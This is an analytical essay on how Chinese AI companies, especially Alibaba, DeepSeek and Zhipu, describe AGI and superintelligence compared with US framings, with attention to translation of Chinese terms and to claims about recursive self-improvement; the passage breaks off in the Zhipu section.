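# Superintelligence as a stage beyond AGI in Chinese industry statements, compared with US framings

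## What AGI and superintelligence mean in English and Chinese

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI that clearly exceeds human ability across most or all of them. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was "a new beginning" and that AI would then move on to ASI, according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). How much his claim differs from American companies' statements depends on what the terms mean, and the usual Chinese term for AGI has two meanings.

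### The English terms

Neither definition is precise, because people differ in ability and "most tasks" leaves open which tasks count. Specialists on China do not agree on a usage either. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "general artificial intelligence" for the point where computers reach, or even exceed, human skills at most or all tasks. The term therefore covers AGI and at least the lower end of superintelligence. A 2022 CSET report had rejected "AGI" as ambiguous, along with its association with human-level intelligence, and preferred "general AI" for broadly capable systems that can work on their own in new circumstances. A reader who sees "general AI" in an English analysis of China therefore can't assume that it means a system as capable as a person.

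The idea of a stage beyond human level is sixty years older than Wu's speech. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

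Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known treatment in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain that matters, and he left open how it would work inside. It might think as people do but much faster, or consist of a great many lesser minds working together, or simply think better. He also wrote the speed of the climb as a fraction:

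rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose the AI does most of the design work itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, because the easy improvements run out, the two effects cancel and growth is only linear. Good's argument gives a reason to expect the AI's intelligence to feed back into its own improvement. It gives much less reason to expect exponential rather than linear growth, and a good part of the later disagreement about superintelligence is over which of these to expect.

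Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a feedback process in which AI systems improve their successors. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in ability that this feedback might cause. A company could have RSI without an intelligence explosion if each round of improvement turned out harder than the last. Superintelligence could also arrive without either if human researchers kept building better systems themselves. Some writers define RSI more narrowly. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, defines it as AI improving itself without human assistance, which would exclude a laboratory where AI writes most of the code and people still direct the research.

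### The Chinese terms

Most of the Chinese vocabulary is easy to take apart.

| Term | Piece by piece | English |
|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng) | 通 through, 用 use; 人 person, 工 work; 智 wisdom, 能 ability | AGI, or general-purpose AI |
| 超级人工智能 (chaoji rengong zhineng) | 超 exceed, 级 grade; then "artificial intelligence" as above | artificial superintelligence |
| 超级智能 (chaoji zhineng) | the same without 人工, "artificial" | superintelligence |
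| 自我迭代 (ziwo diedai) | 自我 self; 迭 by turns, 代 replace | self-iteration |
| 递归自我改进 (digui ziwo gaijin) | 递 pass on, 归 return; 自我 self; 改 change, 进 advance | recursive self-improvement |
| 智能爆发 (zhineng baofa) | 智能 intelligence; 爆 burst, 发 come forth | intelligence explosion |

The first two characters of the first row, 通用, are ambiguous. They describe a thing that serves many purposes or that many people use in common. General Motors is 通用汽车 in Chinese, and a general-purpose chip is a 通用 chip. Before 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI, 通用 can describe either an intelligence as general as a human being's or AI that does many jobs instead of one. English speakers must choose between two phrases for these meanings, but Chinese speakers can use 通用人工智能 for both.

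English is only somewhat clearer. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant pointed out that the words "artificial general intelligence" do not imply a machine better than people at every cognitive task. Taken literally, they describe AI that is capable across several domains. English speakers have come to associate the phrase with human-level ability through usage, and a translator who writes "AGI" conveys that association whether or not the Chinese author intended it.

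### One phrase in the 2017 plan

The effect is easiest to see in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017), in which China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for AI up to 2030. The term 通用人工智能 appears only once, in a box of research topics. It is part of the last of five topics listed under big-data intelligence theory, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven 通用人工智能 mathematical models and theories").

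*A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (Foundation for Law and International Affairs, 2023) translates the plan's phrase as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory", which follows the Chinese word for word and keeps its ambiguity. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", where the second "data" looks like a slip, since 数学 means "mathematical". A translator who read 通用人工智能 as AGI could write "mathematical models and theories of data-driven AGI". The grammar allows all of these because written Chinese has no spaces or hyphens to group the words, so 通用 may modify either "AI" or "models". If it modifies "models", the phrase refers to AI models for general use, and the plan does not mention "general AI" at all.

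The rest of the document supports a modest reading of 通用人工智能. The State Council also used 通用 for high-end general-purpose chips, common software and technical standards shared by civilian and military users. The document's targets concern theory, applications, regulation and industry. By 2030, China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council did not define 通用人工智能 or set a date for it.

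The plan does aim for abilities beyond those of humans, but under other names. The State Council wanted "hybrid enhanced intelligence", in which people and machines work together, to reach a point where "learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels", in the translation by Creemers and colleagues. It also called for superhuman perception. The first combines people and machines, and the second is one narrow ability, so neither is what English speakers normally mean by AGI. The characters 超级智能, "superintelligence", appear in the plan as part of 超级智能计算, in a passage about large-scale computing facilities.

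Analysts have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the 2017 plan about what Beijing wanted. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* opens by stating that China announced its intent to create AGI in the plan. *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that general AI had historically not been an explicit priority for Chinese policymakers, and that the 2017 plan and the documents after it rarely mention such systems.

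Part of the gap comes from CSET's definition of AGI as "broadly capable" AI, which is a weaker claim than readers who expect human-level machines will take it to be. CSET's analysts also reviewed Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, found a significant body of work on technologies that could lead to AGI, and concluded that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine. That finding doesn't depend on how anyone translates the plan. But GovAI's description of the plan itself is better, because a single undefined item in a list of research topics is weak evidence of an announced national intent.

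The same split appeared in April 2023, when the Politburo, the group of 24 senior officials near the top of the Communist Party, used the term in the public summary of a meeting. GovAI translated it as "general artificial intelligence systems" and took the statement as a sign of new interest in promoting them. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI" instead, and opened with China's leaders going public about their concerns over its potential risks. Someone who read only the newspaper could reasonably conclude that the Politburo had begun to worry about human-level machines. The Chinese wording fits equally well if the officials had in mind ChatGPT, which was then five months old.

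An argument can also depend on how a term is translated. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* translates 通用人工智能 as "AGI" when describing local government schemes from 2020 onwards, and concludes that anyone who thinks the Party is indifferent to AGI has misread its policy. Other evidence may support that conclusion, but each local scheme supports it only if the officials in charge meant AGI, and the term alone can't show that they did. Qian accepts "general-purpose AI" as a safe reading for 2017 but not for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which lists 通用人工智能 and "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) as separate items.

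### Reading the term case by case

CSET's translators come close to translating 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" everywhere. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) reports an interview with Zhu, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a note to CSET's English version, the translator writes that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, a CSET interview with Hannas and Chang, the first misconception they set out to correct concerns the Chinese term.

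Zhu doesn't fit that rule neatly. He told Yuan that 通用人工智能 must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of passively following data. He wants it to match human beings in what it can express, and he has built a test for it, the Tong Test, modeled on developmental tests for infants. His concept is much closer to human cognition than the translation "general-purpose AI" suggests to an English reader.

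Where a speaker has defined a term, that definition has to settle its meaning. Wu's Chinese terms appear with the English abbreviations attached, as 通用人工智能(AGI) and 超级人工智能(ASI), in *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (Li, 2025), a report on his speech for the news site Huanqiu. He defined AGI by comparison with human cognition, which rules out the weaker reading. Two English versions word the comparison differently. Geopolitechs has "human-like" general cognitive abilities, while the newsletter ChinaTalk (2025) has "human-level". "Human-like" describes a kind of mind and "human-level" a degree of skill, though Wu's contrast with an ASI that surpasses people makes more sense if he meant degree.

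Use of the English abbreviation "AGI" in China does not prove much by itself. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose customers joke about the hype, and a collaborative Chinese website called "Way to AGI" with more than two million visitors. Most of the website is about building AI products and making money from them. Among hundreds of documents, Qian found two articles that address AGI as a concept, both by the same author, and one of them did not explain what AGI is. She writes that many of the site's users associate "AGI" with Silicon Valley glamour and a quick income. She advises anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI to specify first what they mean by "AGI" and then whom they mean by "China".

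### The companies and people

For the statements about superintelligence, "China" mostly means five companies and a handful of people who run them or lead their research.

- Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that develops the Qwen family of AI models. Eddie Wu (吴泳铭, Wu Yongming) was chief executive of the group, and chairman and chief executive of its cloud business, when he gave the 2025 speech. Lin Junyang (林俊旸) was technical lead of the Qwen models that year.
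- DeepSeek is an AI laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund and publishes its models openly. Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋) founded it, and Qian lists him as its chief executive in 2025.
- Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. Tang Jie (唐杰), a Tsinghua computer scientist, helped to found it. Qian, writing in 2026, gives Zhang Peng (张鹏) as chief executive.
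- Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), a former student at Tsinghua, co-founded it in 2023.
- Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and a large games business, and it develops AI models under the name Hunyuan. In December 2025 it made Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

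## Alibaba's three-stage roadmap from AGI to superintelligence

Wu gave his speech on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, the annual event of Alibaba's cloud business. He said AGI would free people from 80% of routine work so that they could concentrate on creating and exploring. ASI would bring "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" who could solve unsolved problems, from new medicines and materials to interstellar travel. AGI in this sense takes over work that people already know how to do, so it could serve its purpose without outperforming the best human in any field.

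There are two English versions of the speech, and Geopolitechs has the fuller one. ChinaTalk printed a condensed version under a column by Afra, who introduces it as the complete address. It omits Wu's example of designing a car, his forecast of five or six global clouds and his figure for energy use. Both versions accurately translate the stage names and some key phrases that Li quotes in Chinese. Li also describes ASI as Alibaba's "ultimate goal" (终极目标), but Wu doesn't call it that in either English version. In both, he predicts that AI will advance to ASI and presents Alibaba's investment as a way to prepare for it.

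### The stages

Wu named the first stage 智能涌现, "emergence of intelligence", and summed it up as "learning from humans" (学习人). Over several decades people had put nearly all their written knowledge on the internet. Large models learned from that text and developed abilities that nobody had individually programmed, such as holding a conversation, working out what a user wants and reasoning in several steps. Wu cited AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a sign of how far these abilities had developed.

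The second stage is 自主行动, "autonomous action", or "assisting humans" (辅助人), which Wu considered the current stage. A person sets a goal, and the AI breaks it into smaller tasks, uses software or devices to carry them out, and builds new tools where it needs them. In 2025 most agents (AI programs that pursue a task over many steps) could handle only short, standardised jobs. Wu thought better coding would remove this limit, because an agent that can write and test its own software doesn't have to wait for someone to supply the right tool. He claimed that such agents could in theory solve "infinitely complex problems". This is hard to reconcile with his case for the third stage, which starts from AI's lack of facts about the physical world that nobody has recorded for it. Even an agent that codes perfectly would still lack those facts.

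Agents would also give AI the real-world data that the next stage of the roadmap needs. Wu thought that agents and robots might one day outnumber people. As they spread through logistics, manufacturing and research, they would connect AI to most of what happens in the world.

The last stage is "self-iteration" (自我迭代), or "surpassing humans" (超越人). AI would learn directly from raw real-world data and use what it learned to improve itself, with every interaction acting as a small round of further training. After countless rounds, Wu said, AI would exceed human capability and become an early form of ASI. He used the word "singularity" for the point after which technology would advance faster than people can imagine, and gave no date for it.

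Wu had already discussed the physical world at the 2024 conference. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) reports that he spoke then of generative AI "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one". KrASIA also likens the roadmap to Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which end in a "superhuman" level. The two are similar, but DeepMind's levels grade how well a system performs, while Wu also explained how each stage would produce the next.

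### The argument from raw data

Much of the first two stages describes work that AI companies were already doing. The prediction that AI will surpass people depends on stage three, for which Wu gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Outside fields such as mathematics and coding, AI learns mostly from people's summaries of the world.
2. Raw data from the physical world hold patterns that people have missed and that AI could find.
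3. As AI absorbs such data, it will learn to rebuild its own training, including the infrastructure, the flow of data and the design of the model.
4. Therefore AI will surpass human ability.

Wu illustrated the first two steps with a car company. Its chief executive plans next year's model from rounds of user surveys and internal discussions about which features to add or keep. An AI that reads the surveys has only what drivers chose to report in response to the company's questions. If the AI had all of the vehicle's underlying data, he said, it could design a far better car than human teams could through endless discussion.

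Suppose drivers of an electric car complain about its range, and 70% of them say in a survey that they want a bigger battery. Records from the cars might show that few trips come near the battery's limit, and that most of the trouble comes from heating on winter mornings. A more efficient heater would then solve the problem while costing and weighing less than a bigger battery. A team or an AI that had only the survey would have little reason to think of the heater.

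A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the point exact. Let W be what happens in the cars, S the survey, and A whatever the AI learns from the survey alone. Then

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; S)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However clever the AI is, it can't learn more about the cars from the survey than the survey contains. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a car can record thousands of measurements on a single trip.

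In Geopolitechs' transcript, the designer in the example is an AI with direct access to the data, and Wu uses the example to explain why such access would take AI beyond human ability. Afra retells it with an ASI as the designer. That version gives no reason to expect superintelligence, because it assumes the designer is already superintelligent.

### How well it holds up

The first premise fits language models better than it fits AI in general. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from structures that biologists had measured in laboratories. Wu himself pointed to self-driving cars, where companies moved from hand-written rules to systems that learn from sensor data. These cases do little to weaken his argument, because he can reply that they show what raw data does for a narrow system, and that a general system would need similar access to raw data in every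 field.

His stronger claim, that AI must have raw physical data to go beyond human ability, is too broad. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go, played against itself and became stronger than any human player. It used no physical data, but the rules always determined who had won. Mathematics and programming have similar checks, since a computer can verify a formal proof or run a program's tests. AI could therefore become superhuman in those fields without physical data. The best defense of his claim is that superintelligence has to cover most cognitive tasks, and in medicine or engineering, often the only way to find out whether an idea works is to try it in the physical world.

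A Chinese sceptic of self-improvement gives Wu some support on this. *DeepMind首席战略官称AI资本投入为人类史上最大赌注* (2026), a pseudonymous essay republished by the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), applies the same theorem to AI that trains only on its own output, concluding that such a system can't create new information and will amplify its own errors. It cites an Oxford experiment in which a model's output turned into nonsense after nine generations of such training. On this view, only an "open" loop that takes in information from outside can keep improving, and its limit depends on how open the environment is. Wu's raw data would supply such information. But the theorem doesn't fully support the essay's conclusion. The axioms of geometry already imply every theorem that follows from them, so a proof adds no information in this technical sense, yet mathematicians clearly become more capable by finding proofs.

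The car example only weakly supports the second premise. A survey can capture things that no sensor records, such as why a driver nearly bought a different car. The car's data also leaves out people who never bought that car and features that don't exist yet. Raw data still reflects human ideas about what matters, because engineers decided which sensors to install. A record of how people drove last year also doesn't settle how a different car would change their driving.

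Wu has a reasonable answer to most of this. He wanted AI to interact continuously with the world as well as read records of it, which would let it run experiments. It could propose a change to the heating software, send it to a thousand cars and compare them with a thousand others. It could also read the surveys alongside everything else. So the premise is plausible where a company can change a product quickly and measure the result. For a new chassis or a new drug, each experiment takes months or years, which limits how fast the AI can learn.

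The argument is weakest at its third premise. Learning a great deal about cars doesn't teach a model to redesign itself. To rebuild its own training, a model needs to be good at coding and AI research, and Wu had already made coding part of stage two. His case would be clearer if he had separated coding, which gives AI the means to change its training, from raw data, which gives it something new to learn.

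Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, also saw gaps, telling Li that AI could not yet iterate on itself because of unsolved problems with obtaining raw data, with memory that spans text, images and sound, and with autonomous feedback. Autonomous feedback may be the hardest of these, because a system that changes itself has to find out whether the change was an improvement. The Huxiu essay calls this a dead end. If the model evaluates its own work, nobody has reason to trust the result; if a person does it, the process is no longer fully recursive; and if another model does it, someone has to check that model too. Physical measurement avoids this problem in some cases, since a battery's running time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is much less clear what to measure to tell whether a model's general judgement has improved.

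Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a model's score by 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., which stays below 20 points however many rounds there are. If human level is 30 points away, the model never reaches it. Wu could answer that there is no reason to think human ability is a natural limit. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, and a data centre doesn't. That is a good reason to expect superhuman AI in fields with plentiful data and quick feedback. It is a weaker reason to expect AI that exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, and it gives no reason to expect such AI soon.

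### Models as the operating system, clouds as the computer

Wu drew two judgements for Alibaba's business from the roadmap. The first was that large models will become the next operating system, taking over the role of systems such as Windows and Android, which connect programs to the machine they run on. People would program in ordinary language, agents would replace applications, and the model's context (the material it is processing) would serve as memory. Common protocols would connect models to tools, much as standard connectors joined parts of a personal computer. Since anyone could then make software by describing it, Wu expected the number of potential developers to grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Alibaba would keep releasing Qwen models openly and try to make them the "Android" of the AI era.

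Wu's other judgement was that a "super AI cloud" will be the next computer. If each person has dozens or hundreds of agents running day and night, those agents will need data centres with millions of processors. Wu thought only five or six cloud platforms worldwide might be able to meet that demand, and he wanted Alibaba's to be one of them. The two judgements are commercially compatible because a company that gives its models away can still sell the computing power they run on.

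However, neither judgement depends on AI reaching superintelligence. If AI stayed at stage two for decades, with billions of useful agents that never surpassed people, running them would still require models and cloud services. Strong demand for Alibaba's services is therefore weak evidence that AI will reach stage three.

To build the cloud, Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan (about 52 billion dollars) in AI infrastructure under a three-year plan, with more to follow. According to KrASIA, it announced the plan in February 2025, seven months before Wu presented the roadmap and Alibaba's share price jumped. In the condensed translation, Wu says that Alibaba is investing the money "into this vision", so the plan appears to be aimed at ASI. In Geopolitechs' version, however, Wu first calls it a plan for AI infrastructure and says that demand has exceeded expectations, and only then adds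 that spending on this scale can help bring about the era of ASI.

Alibaba has since spent faster than the plan required. *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026) reports capital expenditure of about 67.7 billion yuan for the second quarter of 2026, up 75% on a year earlier. The plan's 380 billion yuan, spread evenly over twelve quarters, would be about 32 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough because the quarterly figure may include spending outside the plan.

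Wu also expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, a figure TechNode (2025) reported too. That is growth of about 26% a year. Li describes it as a tenfold expansion of computing power, but chips have been getting more efficient, so ten times the energy should provide much more than ten times the computing power.

Growth of 26% a year is far slower than the growth Wu described in the consumption of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. He said token consumption was doubling every two to three months, which would multiply it by 16 to 64 times in a year. Either Wu did not expect the doubling to last, or he was counting on very large gains in efficiency.

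### Where AGI belongs in the roadmap

In the September speech, Wu called the arrival of AGI all but certain and then listed three stages on the way to ASI, none of which he called AGI. AGI seems to come at the end of stage two, just before AI begins to surpass people. The best evidence for this is Wu's remark about stage two that better coding is "a necessary step on the path to AGI", which appears only in Geopolitechs' fuller text of the speech.

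Wu changed the stage labels six weeks later, in a speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. In the edited English transcript, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025), the second stage is "the transition toward Artificial General Intelligence" and the third is the realisation of ASI. Wu then summarised the route as going from the emergence of intelligence to AGI and ultimately to ASI. He kept the descriptions "learning from humans", "assisting humans" and "surpassing humans".

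| Version | Stage one | Stage two | Stage three |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, Geopolitechs | emergence of intelligence | autonomous action, still on the path to AGI | self-iteration, leading to early ASI |
| September, TechNode | general intelligence | autonomous action | self-iterating systems |
| November, Zhang's transcript | emergence of intelligence | transition towards AGI | realisation of ASI |

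Unlike the other accounts, TechNode's summary could be read to mean that AGI had already arrived in stage one. The confusion probably comes from Wu's remark that large models had developed "generalized intelligence" from text. Li gives the Chinese term as 泛化智能, which refers to a model's ability to apply what it has learned to new cases, not 通用人工智能 (AGI).

Zhang's article has a similar problem. According to its introduction, Wu declared AGI "a present reality", but in the transcript that follows, he says the world is at the very beginning of a transition towards AGI. The transcript is more reliable, and neither of Wu's 2025 speeches supports the claim that AGI had arrived.

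The more substantial change concerned ASI. In September Wu had said that the path to it was becoming clearer, and in Wuzhen he added that surpassing humans "remains far in the future". The statements are compatible, but an investor who heard only the first could easily have thought Alibaba expected ASI sooner. Wu also opened the Wuzhen speech with the State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 and said that its targets for 2035 were within reach, whereas he had mentioned no government policy in the September keynote.

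### Machine intelligence in 2026

At the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu's main theme was "machine intelligence". He estimated that machines then did less than 3% as much thinking as humanity and predicted that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报, 2026), reports the same forecast as machines doing 99.9% of all thinking, since 1,000 ÷ 1,001 is about 99.9%. Going from 3% of human thinking to 1,000 times human thinking would be an increase of about 33,000 times.

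It is hard to say what these numbers measure. The press release from Alibaba (2026) quotes Wu's ratio without a unit, and the ratio would vary greatly depending on whether it counted tokens, hours of work or problems solved. The forecast is also about quantity, whereas the 2025 speech described superintelligence in terms of ability. Wu comes closer to linking the two in *阿里吴泳铭：全力投入 AI 基础设施建设* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (IThome), where he says that every specialised field could have a million or more AI scientists and experts. Bostrom allowed for a very large group of ordinary minds as one form of superintelligence, but a million researchers achieve much more than a thousand only if they can divide up the problem.

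Alibaba still talked about ASI. According to another article in Lianhe Zaobao (联合早报), *阿里巴巴发布号称性能最强AI晶片 加码数据中心建设* (2026), Wu repeated that the path to it was gradually becoming clearer. The article also says that under his leadership Alibaba had made achieving AGI a core direction. Alibaba also planned larger models. Its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the company wanted later models to have between 5 and 10 trillion. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) connects these plans with Alibaba's pursuit of ASI.

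The account of how AI would get there had changed more. 李信马 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that Wu now named recursive self-improvement as the specific route to superintelligence. Alibaba also presented experiments in which, it claimed, Qwen had begun to do this. An article by a writer who uses the name Shan Zhu (山竹), *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026), describes the training experiment in most detail:

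1. Qwen3.8-Max read logs from internal tests and feedback from users to find its own weaknesses.
2. It set up a process for generating data and produced training examples aimed at those weaknesses.
3. It designed experiments and diagnosed errors.
4. After tests on a small model, the data that had worked went into the training of the large one.

The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 "effective" rounds. The updated Qwen3.8-Max then scored 45 on an index of model ability compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, up from 40. Alibaba combined self-improvement with other post-training (training that refines a model after its main training run), and the published figures don't separate the two, so the gain can't be credited to self-improvement alone. The word "effective" (有效) suggests that other rounds didn't help, and their number would affect how impressive 33 is.

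Sources differ on how much people contributed. IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026) reports that the system ran with "zero participation" by humans, and Alibaba's English release describes fully automated runs. Khaleej Times reports that Wu claimed progress with "limited human involvement". These accounts could all be true if people set up the system and then left it alone for the month. In that case, the run would fit Qian's narrow definition of recursive self-improvement, which excludes human assistance, but the project as a whole might not.

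In another experiment, the model adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to a new Alibaba chip it had not seen before, and raised the amount of work each copy could do by 96%. In a chip-design task, it worked for more than 60 hours, used design software more than 10,000 times and reduced the area of one component by 42% without loss of performance. All of these results are Alibaba's own claims. The last two largely avoid the problem of a model marking its own work, because speed and area are easy to measure.

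In the 2025 roadmap, Wu put the connection to raw physical data first and expected self-learning to develop as AI absorbed more of that data. The Qwen experiments began instead with self-learning, using logs, user feedback, software and a chip specification that were already in digital form. They support the idea that AI can take over parts of its own training, though the model changed its training data and not its architecture. They don't test the more distinctive part of Wu's argument, that raw data from the physical world would reveal patterns people have missed.

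Wu also reframed his infrastructure target, now wanting Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. In 2025 he had promised a tenfold rise in energy use without giving a starting figure, so it isn't clear whether the new target is higher. The two targets would roughly match if Alibaba Cloud had about 2 gigawatts in 2022.

Wu's reported remarks to financial analysts on the earnings call of 19 November 2026 were much more practical. According to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026), he said Qwen was training its next generation of models on chips from Alibaba's own semiconductor unit. He expected the combination of in-house chips and models to lower computing costs and speed up application development. The report has no mention of ASI.

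## AGI as the stated goal of other Chinese AI companies

Wu distinguished AGI from superintelligence and treated AGI as the starting point for reaching superintelligence. Leaders of other Chinese AI companies mostly name only AGI as the goal, but some of them use the term to include abilities well beyond human level.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's interest in AGI predates the company. In April 2023 Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and DeepSeek was founded a month later, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2024 Liang told Yu, a journalist for an offshoot of the Chinese business site 36Kr, "Our destination is AGI," according to the English version in The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). He thought large language models might be necessary for reaching AGI and expected to see it in his lifetime.

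Much more detail comes from a leaked transcript of an online meeting that Liang held with investors on 20 May 2026. The transcript spread across Chinese social media in late July, and The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, translated part of the question-and-answer session. Coco Feng of the South China Morning Post (2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*) calls it the clearest glimpse yet of Liang's thinking, but reports that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. Bloomberg hadn't verified it either. But Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek had suspended its next fundraising partly because online reports of the meeting frustrated Liang (Fortune, 2026).

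The meeting probably took place, with AGI as its main theme. According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), an institution involved in the investment confirmed the meeting to the National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, and considered the contents credible. The press had also reported the gist long before the transcript appeared. TMTPost published *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) two days after the meeting. In June, Jiang and Chen wrote in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors the month before.

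The transcript is good evidence that Liang told investors AGI came first, but much weaker evidence for any claim that depends on the exact wording. Software transcribed the recording and an AI organised the text. The text doesn't identify the speakers, so whoever attributed answers to Liang had to infer that he was speaking. In one exchange, what seems to be the same term appears as "MILES" in the question and "MIS" in the reply.

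In the quotations that 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, chose for a Hangzhou newspaper, Liang says that DeepSeek does only AGI and that everything else is a by-product (副产物). He was willing to give up a good deal for it. 凤凰网财经 (2026), in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光*, lists video generation and 3D among the fields he was leaving alone, and quotes him as saying that DeepSeek gives things up to improve its chances of achieving AGI. The same article sets out his route:

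1. chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (2025)
2. agents (2026)
3. continual learning, where a model keeps learning from its work after training
4. self-iteration (自我迭代), the term Wu used for his third stage
5. AI that helps people develop more advanced AI
6. embodied AI

Liang called this a "gradual singularity" (渐进的奇点), and AGI isn't one of its steps. When an investor asked whether AGI would arrive without any critical point, Liang agreed that it would, though he thought progress could become non-linear once AI sped up AI research. If nobody can say when AI becomes AGI, it is also hard to say when a stage after AGI would begin. Liang could therefore be as ambitious as Wu without using the word "superintelligence."

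Another investor asked Liang whether training on human data would limit AI to humanity's past knowledge. Liang thought AI could get past that limit "within a certain range", and gave the example of a move by AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, that no human had seen before. He allowed that there might be a ceiling nobody can see yet. His example was much narrower than the investor's question, which was about human knowledge in general.

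Liang comes closest to defining AGI when he explains why AI can't yet replace employees. A person learns on the job, whereas an AI needs all the relevant context again for each new task. He also thought DeepSeek's endpoint "may be embodiment", because most people need physical labour, not another computer interface. A machine that met this standard could do any worker's job, at a desk or in a warehouse, but it wouldn't have to do the job better than the best human.

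Journalists often supply the definition of AGI that Liang left out. In reporting that DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in developing AGI, Semafor explains the term as AI that exceeds human capabilities. The explanation is Semafor's own, but a reader could easily conclude from it that DeepSeek had announced superintelligence as its goal.

According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

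### Zhipu's five levels

Zhipu's leaders have talked about AGI openly for years. A company timeline in slides from a Zhipu open day in early 2024 ends with "2024+ 瞄向AGI" ("aiming at AGI"). In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng says AGI has been the goal since the day the company was founded. Zhipu gave investors the same account when it applied to list its shares in Hong Kong. Directors tend to word listing documents more carefully than interviews because they are legally responsible for the contents, though a founding aim is vague enough that it would be hard to prove false.

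Zhang told his interviewer that AGI has no authoritative definition and that people can probably achieve it if they define it sensibly. He said one view is that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities, and added that Zhipu had its own definition.

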